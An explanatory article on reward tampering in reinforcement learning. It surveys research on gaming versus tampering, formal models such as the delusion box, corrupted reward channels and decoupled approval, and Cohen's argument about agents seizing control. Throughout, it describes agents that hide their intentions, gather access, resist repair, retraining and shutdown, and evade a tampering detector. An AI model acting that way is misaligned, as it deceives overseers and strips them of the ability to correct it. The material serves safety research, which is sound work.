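# Durable reward tampering and the long preparation it would require

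## What reward tampering is and what it takes to make it last

Reward tampering is interference by an AI system with the process that computes its reward. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward for how well it does. A program with access to whatever produces the reward can raise it without doing the work the reward is supposed to measure. Most discussion concerns a single act of interference. Keeping the reward high for years takes much more work, because hardware fails, electricity costs money, and the system's owners will repair it once they notice the tampering.

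### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal parameters) so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

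A run of steps from a start to a finish is an episode: one game of chess, say, or one coding task. The rewards collected along the way make up the return, for which OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, gives two formulas. The simpler one adds up the rewards in a fixed window of steps:

R = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The alternative has no last step, and shrinks each reward according to how far off it is, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

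R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its undiscounted value, and a reward 1,000 steps away for about 0.004 percent. With γ at 0.9999, the reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 90 percent. The window and the discount factor together set the agent's planning horizon, and any plan with a long unrewarded beginning depends heavily on both.

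Writers on AI safety sometimes use "episode" in a stricter sense. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behavior during training to gain power, defines it roughly as the span of time beyond which training does not penalize a model for ignoring consequences of its actions. This span need not match one game or task. If training gave a chess program credit for how its play today affected its results tomorrow, the episode would cover both days.

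Reward also differs from a score in an evaluation. When a laboratory puts a finished model through an exam and publishes a result of 71 percent, nothing in the model changes. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, separate the two roles: an evaluation measures how well an agent performs the intended task, while feedback is what the agent learns from. They assume that the evaluation is out of the agent's reach. Feedback comes from some mechanism that sits in the same world as the agent, so the agent may be able to influence it. (One grading program can of course serve in both roles on different days.)

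Training a policy on reward does not guarantee that it will aim at reward. *Scheming AIs* treats the idea that it will as a substantive hypothesis about what training produces, and compares an engineer who tries to make good widgets with one who tries to get good performance reviews. As long as the reviews are accurate, the two may make the same widgets. A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, much as the second engineer works for good reviews. The arguments about long-term tampering mostly concern reward-seekers.

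### The warehouse robot

A robot might be trained to carry parcels from a delivery bay to outbound shelves while a camera films the shelves. Once a minute, a program counts the parcels in the picture and writes a number between 0 and 1 to memory. The training software reads that number and adjusts the robot's policy. The reward process consists of the camera, the program, the memory location, the cables between them and the supervisor who can revise the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in much the same way, to mean an implemented reward function, the mechanism that gathers its input, and sometimes a way for the user to update the function.

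In textbook theory, an agent cannot reach the process that determines its reward, but in a real warehouse it can. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that even the score of a board game has to come from some physical sensor or circuit, which an agent with enough freedom of action could alter. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, extended the point to human judgment, noting that if the reward depends on a person's preferences, the task is specified in that person's head, and an agent can influence those preferences.

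Suppose first that the robot fills the shelves with empty cartons. The program counts boxes but can't check what is in them, so the number goes to 1. The camera and the program have worked as designed, and the fault is in what the designers chose to count. The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming a reward function and don't count it as tampering. The broader term, reward hacking, covers any way of getting high reward that the designers did not intend, whether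 or not the reward process stays intact.

The robot would be tampering with its reward if it hung a photograph of full shelves in front of the lens, or got into the computer and wrote a 1 into memory. The photograph corrupts the information that reaches the reward function, while an edit to the program or its output corrupts the function itself. Everitt and colleagues analyze these as separate problems with separate remedies. An older word for such behavior is wireheading. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) traces the term to the experiments of James Olds and Peter Milner, who in 1954 stimulated "reward" directly through an electrode in a rodent's brain. AI researchers adopted the word for agents that directly manipulate their own reward signal.

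The distinction between gaming and tampering is not always clear. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead hovered between it and the camera, so that the human evaluator saw what looked like a grasp. They classify this as a case of misjudged specification. But the hand made the camera's picture misleading without altering the camera, and the warehouse photograph does much the same thing. Everitt and colleagues offer a usable test for tampering with the reward function itself. An agent tampers when its influence on the function breaks a condition the designers rely on, such as the source code staying as they wrote it.

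The photograph also won't last, because a worker will take it down in the morning. Durable tampering means keeping the number at 1 for years, which adds more to the task than it may seem. In REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples, the reward exists only as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push either of them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which uses the same platform, explains that pushing one block falsifies the next reading, while pushing the other falsifies every reading from then on. A single push can therefore corrupt the reward permanently without any preparation, because nobody in the simulation puts the block back. In a warehouse, people would reverse the change, so how long tampering lasts there depends less on the act itself than on who controls the things that could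 undo it.

According to AISafety.info, an introductory site, an AI that set its own reward to the maximum and then did nothing more could be harmless, but a powerful one that also took steps to keep people from interrupting it could be a serious problem.

### What lasting control of the reward requires

The general reasoning applies to many goals besides tampering. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), following a 2008 argument by Stephen Omohundro, notes that an agent that maximizes a sum over the future will take some actions that add nothing to the sum directly. It will protect itself, since it collects nothing more once it is destroyed or switched off, and it will gather computing power and energy, since these make it more effective at almost anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues against building autonomous superhuman systems, applies the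 reasoning to an agent that intends to overwrite its reward. For the warehouse robot, the requirements are roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Why years of high reward depend on it | If only the current episode counts |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the camera, the program or the stored number | Without it the robot can only do the work or game the program as written | Still necessary |
| A running computer | The number has to exist somewhere, and so does the agent that collects it | The owners already supply it |
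| Energy and maintenance | Cameras break, disks wear out, and owners stop paying for a robot that does no work | Drops out |
| Protection from repair | One corrected line of code ends the scheme | Necessary until the last reward arrives |
| Protection from retraining | New weights may produce a robot that no longer tampers | Drops out if retraining waits for the episode to end |
| Protection from shutdown | A robot without power collects nothing | Necessary until the episode ends |
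| Concealment | Discovery before the protections are in place brings repair, retraining or shutdown | Necessary until the last reward arrives |

Concealment has to come before tampering, because an agent that tampers on the first day reveals what it is doing while its owners can still stop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that an agent that wants its tampering to last would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking control, hide its intentions in the meantime and build up the power to carry the plan out. It might ignore the reward available before then, except where collecting it helped to avoid suspicion. This period, in which the agent gathers access, resources and protection, is the preparation phase. Much of it could look like ordinary diligent work to an observer.

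On one view, the list of preparations has no end. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the idea that sending the reward was itself what satisfied us, so an advanced agent may come to aim at the signal alone. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a popular account of the same work, describes an agent whose reward is a number seen by a camera. However well the agent guards the camera, a little more energy would lower the remaining risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people, so it competes with humanity for all available energy.

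That conclusion holds only for an agent that maximizes the probability of reward forever and never regards the camera as safe enough. If the robot's discount factor makes everything beyond ten years negligible, asteroids barely affect its plans, but it still needs electricity and still needs the repair crew to stay away. The short list of preparations therefore requires much weaker assumptions than the endless one.

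A model that cares only about reward within a single episode needs less. It doesn't need energy or maintenance, or usually protection from retraining, and its remaining needs last only until the episode ends. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes this kind of model from one that would maximize its reward over all time, and criticizes how quickly people move from the first idea to the second. For example, a robot that cares only about today's shift needs the photograph to stay up until the shift is over, but has no use for next year's spare parts.

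*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of the planning horizon in a small grid world with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera sees a block go in. The designers want one block in the hole. An agent with a long enough horizon first pushes a block into the camera's line of sight, which earns nothing in itself, and then puts both blocks in the hole. An agent that optimizes one step at a time, and whose reward includes an overseer's advance approval of each action, puts one block in the hole and never learns to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the released version of this experiment and confirmed the published difference between ordinary training and the short-horizon method. Blocking the camera is a simple example of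 a preparation phase, but nobody in this world looks for tampering or repairs the camera, so the agent has no need to hide what it did. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon does not prevent a hack that earns its reward in a single step.

Episodes can be long. If one task runs for three weeks, the agent needs power, concealment and protection from repair throughout. Release to customers also does not necessarily end the threat of retraining. *Scheming AIs* assumes that developers will keep sampling a deployed model's interactions, assigning rewards to them and updating the weights, which it calls online training. In that case, an agent with long-term aims has to plan for possible correction for as long as it is in use.

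### Language models at work

Unlike the robot, a language model that answers a customer or fixes a bug usually has no reward signal to seize. Its developers computed rewards during training, on their own machines, and used them to change the weights. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and the model receives no reward. If the company later picks that conversation for further training, some other process will assign the reward, perhaps weeks afterwards and out of the model's reach.

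The model may have access to a grader, which could be a suite of tests that its code must pass or a scorer, the automatic procedure that decides whether it completed a task. For language models, "tampering" therefore mostly means corrupting a grader or a test, and this corrupts a reward only if someone trains on the result. Farquhar and colleagues built a case in which the result was used in training. A version of Google's Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, and its reward for the code was based on the share of its own tests that the code passed. A second language model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good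 tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, so the result shows how such tampering can arise but gives little idea of how often it does. It is also a borderline case of the kind described above, because writing the tests was part of the model's assignment.

A model may attack a grader even when no reward depends on it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that an agent trained by reinforcement keeps acting to maximize the reward its training leads it to anticipate, even if none ever comes after deployment. That would explain the attack if training produced a reward-seeker. A plain habit of making tests pass would also explain it, but the two explanations differ on how long the tampering would last. A habit of this kind ends with the task, because the grader usually runs once and the model then has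 no score to keep high. Only an agent that looks past the task has a reason to secure the machine on which the grader will run next month.

Whether the long preparation makes durable tampering more or less dangerous depends on three questions. The first is whether the preparation exposes the plan. Every item in the table requires actions that someone could observe, but a capable agent might make them look like part of its job. The second is whether the agent's other learned values would lead it to reject the plan along the way. Training may also have left the robot with an aversion to deceiving people or resisting a stop command, and a plan that runs for months involves many decisions at which that aversion could change what the robot does. Putting a photograph over a lens takes a minute and involves far fewer such decisions. The third is whether the result is worse than that of a quick hack,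 and by how much. A fooled camera leaves the warehouse with a day of missing parcels, whereas a robot that has secured its own power supply and can keep the repair crew out has removed its owners' means of correcting it.

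## How formal models represent an agent that can change its own reward

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, cannot represent tampering because actions in it can change the state of the world but not the reward function. The model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number.

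Between 2011 and 2021, researchers built several models that drop this assumption. The models differ in what the agent can alter and in how many of the factors that affect durable tampering they include: preparation time, the resources it takes, people who might notice, and an off switch.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) starts from an idealized agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No real computer could run it, but it is useful for theory because nothing it does is due to a lack of intelligence.

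One formal model places a device called the delusion box between the agent and the world. The box applies a function to each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At each step, the agent chooses both a program that specifies this function and an ordinary action in the world. At the start, the box passes observations through unchanged. But because the reward is part of the observation, the agent can write a program that replaces whatever reward it earned with a 1, the maximum.

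An agent that isn't sure it has such a box faces a gamble. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r̄ the reward the agent expects from honest work if it does. Programming the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), on the generous assumption that honest work earns the maximum in a world without a box. Programming the box is therefore the better choice once

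p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will do so by the time it is about 91 percent sure. A higher expected reward from honest work raises this threshold, but only the maximum reward removes the incentive to use the box.

Ring and Orseau compared this reinforcement learner with three other agents. A goal-seeking agent, which succeeds when its observations match a target, uses the box if faking those observations is faster than reaching the goal. A prediction-seeking agent, which succeeds when it guesses its next observation, uses the box to make its observations trivial to guess. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because playing back the agent's own program teaches it nothing about the world.

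Up to this point, nothing could change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau then moved the code into the world, where events could overwrite it, and added a fifth agent, the survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its code intact. In the special case they worked through, the code can only be the original program, which sets the box to output 1, or a "simpleton", which sets it to output 0. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best reinforcement learner behaves just like the survival agent, and the original task no longer affects what it does. The reinforcement learner can also keep watching for threats, because the box alters only its reward and lets other information through. Goal-seekers and prediction-seekers have to falsify what they see, which leaves them unable to see threats.

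Ring and Orseau come closest to describing a preparation phase in a remark about the goal-seeking agent. It might first look for a "safe state" in the world and only then switch on the box, and they list hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach that state. The remark is informal, and the model does not determine how long the search would take or what it would require. They present most of their findings as "statements" with "arguments", adding proofs where they can. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later drew a much stronger conclusion from related reasoning.

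### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn about its real task when some of its rewards are wrong. Its corrupt-reward decision process extends the standard model with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower but leaves rewards in the kitchen unchanged. It can also represent a software bug, a badly chosen score or a deliberate hijacking.

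"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures agents by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew everything from the start. Its no-free-lunch theorem says that if any true reward function could lie behind the rewards an agent sees, no strategy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst possible. For example, a robot that observes a reward of 1 in the shower may suspect that the shower has corrupted its reward signal. But if it bakes cakes instead and gets rewarded for that, the cake reward may be the corrupted one, and further rewards of the same kind won't show which is true.

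Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that maximizes observed reward can do badly even if it knows that only a few states are corrupt, that it can never get trapped, and that many states have high true reward. In some worlds that meet these assumptions, its average regret is 1 − 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of states. With 25 states that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. An agent that uses reward only as evidence about the true reward does just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. In a small grid simulation, some tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward. Agents that picked at random among all the high-scoring tiles averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 in true reward, although the results varied a lot from run to run.

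The more thorough remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The house robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and the agent can ask about either state from either one. If it is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, those values must be correct, because an error would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives information about each state only while it is there, so the same readings leave three possibilities for the true rewards. In general, the agent can recover the true rewards if it can check each state from one that is certain not to be corrupt, or from more than twice as many states as could be corrupt.

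### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are its rewards and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. For the warehouse robot, one chain of arrows runs from the robot's action through the parcels on the shelves to the reward, and another runs from the action through the counting program to the reward. The owners want the robot to earn its reward through the parcels.

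In their 2021 work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to find instrumental goals, which are events the agent can cause that raise its observed reward. They relied on two rules. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. And if every path from it to a reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to get better information from it. These rules can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because even when the required path exists, the actual numbers might make the influence worthless.

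The edited program and the photograph over the lens affect the reward through different paths in the diagram. To represent the edited program, the diagram needs a node for the reward function at each moment, written Θ. The reward at time t is then R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world, and tampering follows the path from action to Θ to reward. To represent the photograph, the diagram needs a node for the relation between the world and the observation that the reward function takes as input. Tampering then follows the path from action to that relation to observation to reward.

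### Rocks and diamonds, step by step

The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the designers want diamonds in a goal area. Two numbers, stored on tiles of the same grid, make up the reward function:

reward per step = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks past a tile that represents the user, both are corrected. Each setting also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that setting between +1 and −1. The designers rely on the agent not to avoid the user or step on the settings. Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three.

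| What happens to the settings | θ_rock | θ_diamond | Best contents of the goal area | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 | −1 | Two rocks | 2 |
| The user corrects them | −1 | +1 | One diamond | 1 |
| The agent flips the diamond setting | +1 | +1 | Everything | 3 |

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, calculating each one under the settings in force at the time. It receives 2 per step if it leaves the settings alone. The user's correction would lower that to 1, while stepping once on the diamond setting raises it to 3. So the agent flips the diamond setting, makes sure that no correction by the user remains in effect, and pushes everything into the goal area. It earns nothing while walking to the setting, so the walk increases its total reward only if enough of the episode remains to make up for those steps.

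Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward settings would hold up indefinitely against increasingly capable agents, so they prefer to remove the agent's motive to change them. Their method, current-reward-function optimization, goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores all of them with the reward function it has at time k. It therefore maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), whereas the standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t).

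The standard agent expects 3 per step from a full goal area. The current-reward agent uses the settings in force at the start, which count the diamond as −1, so it values the same goal area at 2 − 1 = 1. That is less than the 2 it gets from the rocks alone, so it has no reason to flip the diamond setting. The agent would benefit from a more generous present function, but that function is already fixed by the time it chooses an action.

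How an agent acts toward the user depends on whether it foresees changes to its own reward function. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that foresees such changes "TI-considering" and one that does not "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency. Plainer names for the two are change-aware and change-blind, respectively.

The change-aware agent predicts that after meeting the user it will use the corrected settings, and so will clear out the rocks and bring in the diamond. Under its present settings, that outcome scores −1 per step, compared with 2 for the rocks. It therefore avoids both the user and the settings and gathers rocks, which is the wrong task.

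The change-blind agent plans as though it will always want rocks. It ignores the effect that meeting the user would have on its goal, so it does not avoid the user. After the user corrects its settings, it gathers the diamond, as the designers intended.

### A reason to prepare without wanting a higher number

The change-aware agent has no interest in overwriting its reward, but it has a reason to protect the function that computes it. Omohundro's 2008 argument also applies here. An agent will want to preserve its goals because it will stop working toward them once they change.

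Suppose a warehouse robot judges the future by its current counting program, which accepts empty cartons, and learns that an engineer will correct the program on Friday. After the correction it would stop stacking empty cartons, so the shelves would hold less by the current program's count. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the engineer out, which means getting the necessary access before Friday and hiding its actions until then. Durable tampering requires several of the same preparations, although this robot would gain nothing by writing a 1 into memory. An overseer who caught it collecting passwords couldn't tell from that alone whether it was protecting its counting program or preparing to tamper with its reward.

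Walking around the user already counts as tampering by Everitt and colleagues' test, but the motive is different and isn't always harmful. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes experiments on an earlier version of the grid, where the reward function correctly favored diamonds from the start and the agent could change it by pushing a word around. Rocks outnumbered diamonds, and a standard agent soon learned to push the word so that rocks would count. A current-reward agent left the word alone. It collected less reward but did much better at gathering diamonds. An agent that protected this correct function from accidents would have helped its designers.

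*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 proof by Everitt and others that self-modification is harmless if the agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, dangerous if it cares only about the utility it will experience later, and still risky if it ignores the effects of modification, because it then has no reason to avoid a bad one. The safety of the first kind of agent depends on how good its current utility function is, so designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental changes to that function or about losing the ability to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that some variants of SARSA, a common training algorithm, may be naturally change-aware, while Q-learning, another common algorithm, may be naturally change-blind.

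These conclusions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not future versions of itself. For the change-aware agent, it must also carry no information about how the world works, because otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

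A different design gives the agent an incentive to seek the correction. The agent treats the user's input as evidence about an intended reward function that it can neither observe directly nor alter. In the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusts what the user tells it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive to gather information can also cause problems, because the agent might interrogate the user by force.

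None of this solves the problem of the photograph over the lens, because the present reward function would accept the photograph too. In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function see only the same four tiles at a time. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can cover part of this view with a picture of a diamond. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four tiles with pictures and walk to the goal area. The agent does have a reason not to block its view, because it needs the same camera to find its way. A warehouse robot that navigated with a separate camera from the one that counts the parcels would have no such reason.

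To address this problem, Bill Hibbard proposed computing reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it sees, since an agent that has put a picture in front of its sensors knows it is a picture. This requires the agent to have an accurate model of the world and the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without an accurate model has simpler problems than wireheading, and may be destroyed by a basic mistake before it could wirehead.

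### REALab and decoupled approval

Kumar and colleagues built REALab in 2020 to observe tampering in trained neural networks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. The simulator records both the true score and the score the agent reads off two movable blocks, so the researchers could count an episode as tampered if the scores ever differed by more than 10.

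According to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, a standard reinforcement learner tampered in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent whose reward came through a secure channel earned 14.8 and disturbed the blocks in 6 percent of episodes, which gives an idea of how often that happens by accident.

The researchers then made two changes. The first replaced reward with approval. At each step a supervisor, which was another trained network, scored an action for its overall consequences, and the agent maximized only the next score, with a discount factor of 0. Tampering fell to 18 percent under one training algorithm and 26 percent under another. The short planning horizon stopped the agents from preparing to tamper by going out of their way to reach the blocks, but they still picked up the blocks when the route to the apples happened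 to pass close by.

The other change, decoupling, dealt with much of what was left. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other. Training uses only the answer to the question. Suppose the agent has just pressed a button that adds 100 to any score it receives. The extra 100 lands on the verdict about an action that has nothing to do with the button. Over many steps every action gets the same bonus, which favors none of them. In symbols, if δ(s,k) is the honest approval of action k in state s, and c is the corruption, the average training update is proportional to

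E[(δ(s,k) + c) · ∇ log π(k|s)]

where π(k|s) is the probability that the policy chooses k, and ∇ log π(k|s) is the direction in which to adjust the network to make k more likely. Those directions average to zero over the policy's own choices, and c does not depend on k, so the term containing c vanishes. With decoupling, tampering fell to 6 percent under one algorithm, level with the secure agent, and to 12 percent under the other. The true returns were 13.7 and 11.9. All of these figures are averages over only two training runs.

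The proof assumes that the corruption is the same whatever the agent asks about. This assumption fails when an action raises approval of itself in particular, as when an agent persuades its supervisor to approve of persuasion. The benefit of short-sightedness also depends on how much one action can do. A single instruction to another program may start a long sequence of tampering that the agent never had to plan step by step.

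The researchers also tried to catch tampering directly by training a detector on examples. It caught all the tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50 percent. That agent eventually learned to shift each block a little at a time, alternating between them. In 46 percent of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector.

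REALab also showed how much trial-and-error learning depends on stumbling across an opportunity. When the researchers placed the blocks too far from the apples, agents never discovered that they could move the blocks, and the researchers saw tampering only after bringing the blocks closer. Kumar and colleagues expected large, permanent changes to the reward to attract a planning agent more than small or temporary ones, but they also thought the large, permanent changes would be easier for designers to block in advance.

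### How the models treat time, cost, detection and shutdown

| Model | Preparation time | Cost | Detection | Shutdown or repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusion box | A remark about finding a safe state | None for using the box | The world cannot read the box's program | The world can overwrite the agent's code |
| Corrupt-reward process | Disappears in the long-run average | Steps taken to reach a corrupt state | None | None |
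| Causal influence diagrams, with the grid | Steps taken to reach the settings | Reward missed on the way | None | The user can correct the reward function |
| REALab | Walking to the blocks | Apples missed on the way | One agent faced a detector | The detector could end the episode |

The corrupt-reward process takes the least account of time. Its main results average regret over an unlimited future, so an agent that spends ten thousand steps securing a corrupt state does as well as one that enters it immediately. Other work leaves out time by design. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a chess agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent predicts both what its sensor will report and how good the resulting position will really be. These predictions agree in an honest game but differ when the sensor is rigged, because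 the agent is then sure of seeing a win but not of having won. If the agent may take only actions for which the predictions match, it has no incentive to wirehead. The proof covers the moment of tampering, but the model has no earlier step in which the agent could prepare.

Models that leave out the time tampering takes and what the agent gives up for it make tampering look more inevitable than it would be in practice. If the delusion box works at once and the agent gives up nothing to use it, an agent that wants more reward needs only to be confident that the box exists. If the agent must first work for a hundred steps without reward, its choice also depends on its discount factor and the chance of failure. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) explicitly models what an agent gives up to tamper. In its model, the reward from tampering is capped, and the best policy solves the task in every layout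 the researchers checked. Agents that tamper in those layouts do so because they have learned badly, and they return to the task when tampering requires them to give up more than a certain amount.

The lack of detection matters more for the preparation phase. An unwatched agent has no reason to behave well for a month to win more access, so these models can't show whether a long plan is likely to be discovered. REALab's detector is a partial exception, but it checked only for the tampering itself, and it could only penalize the agent and end the episode. It had no way to get an engineer to repair the blocks or investigate what the agent had done beforehand.

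*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) derives both shutdown resistance and an incentive to tamper with reward from a single decision model. Shutdown brings zero reward from then on, so the best policy resists it whenever continuing is worth more. Tampering guarantees a fixed high reward at every later step and is worth more than any course of action without it. In this model, tampering is a single action that always succeeds, so the agent runs no risk that it will prompt someone to shut the agent down. A real agent would need to prepare because it would face that risk.

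The agents in all four models also have only one objective at a time. A current-reward agent may change its objective when the user corrects it, but it never has an aversion to deceiving the user that could outweigh its interest in rocks. No competing motive makes these agents more reluctant to carry out a plan with a thousand steps than a plan with one.

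## The case that lasting tampering is more dangerous than a quick hack

An agent that overwrites its reward on Monday and loses power on Tuesday gains only one day of high reward. An agent that counts rewards years ahead would do better to first stop anyone who could cut the power. The argument that durable tampering is more dangerous rests on the difference between these two plans. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne made this argument in 2022, starting with why a capable agent would aim at the reward signal at all.

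### The box and the camera

In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that the box is a way to assume away the difficulty of measuring what people want. Anything that still goes wrong must therefore come from sending the reward through physical equipment.

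The agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Reward could equal the number on the box (the box hypothesis, which Cohen calls the distal model) or the number the camera sees (the camera hypothesis, or proximal model). Both fit every past reward, because nothing has ever come between the box and the lens. But an agent would behave very differently depending on which one it believed. It can raise the number on the box only by improving the world, whereas it can change what the camera sees by putting a sheet of paper in front of the lens.

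A rational agent with a long future would want to find out which hypothesis is right. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, a million steps remain, and the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10 percent probability. If that hypothesis is true, tampering could add 0.4 to each reward, so finding out is worth roughly 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 40,000 and takes only a few steps. An agent that cared only about the next five rewards, and thought the box hypothesis a billion times more likely, would have no reason to find out.

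The agent can test the box hypothesis by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, because the camera transmits whatever number is in front of it. This refutes the hypothesis, and according to The Conversation, the agent works from then on to maximize the number its camera records.

The designers might try to rule out the camera hypothesis in advance by covering the lens themselves and pressing a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward. Cohen replies that the hypothesis survives if it is amended slightly, so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. A long series of such amendments might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate this.

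So far the agent has only held up a sheet of paper. The danger comes from its interest in how long the paper stays up. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that an agent able to take over the world would hack its own code first, because that would be easier. Cohen answered that such a hack would be a poor way to get reward for long, because people would notice and shut the agent down. The hack would provide lasting reward only if the agent also stopped anyone from undoing it. On this view, a capable agent would use the hack only as part of a plan to take control. Cohen also doubts that less capable agents would attempt something between a quick hack and a takeover, since people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad. If so, good behavior by agents too weak to take control is weak evidence of how stronger ones would behave.

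### Which assumptions matter most

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen names exceptions to most of them.

| Assumption | Reason to expect it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Success at an unfamiliar task requires working out what counts as success | Narrow tasks for which a trained habit is enough |
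| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Ordinary progress in reinforcement learning probably leads there | Agents that someone has deliberately made pessimistic |
| It has no overwhelming initial bias toward the box hypothesis | An agent that has to understand computers and cameras anyway can easily imagine the alternative | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is by far the simplest explanation |
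| Testing the hypotheses costs little | A brilliant agent can usually think of a cheap experiment | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would let it take control from people | An agent at work in the real world has a great many options | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose episode ends when the door opens |
| It would beat weaker opponents wherever winning is possible | This is close to what "more advanced" means | Opponents as capable as the agent |

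The assumptions about hypotheses, planning, bias and testing imply that the agent will aim at the reward signal. The assumptions about taking control and beating opponents imply that this aim will put it in competition with people for resources. *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research, predicts that people would lose this competition and have no energy left for growing food.

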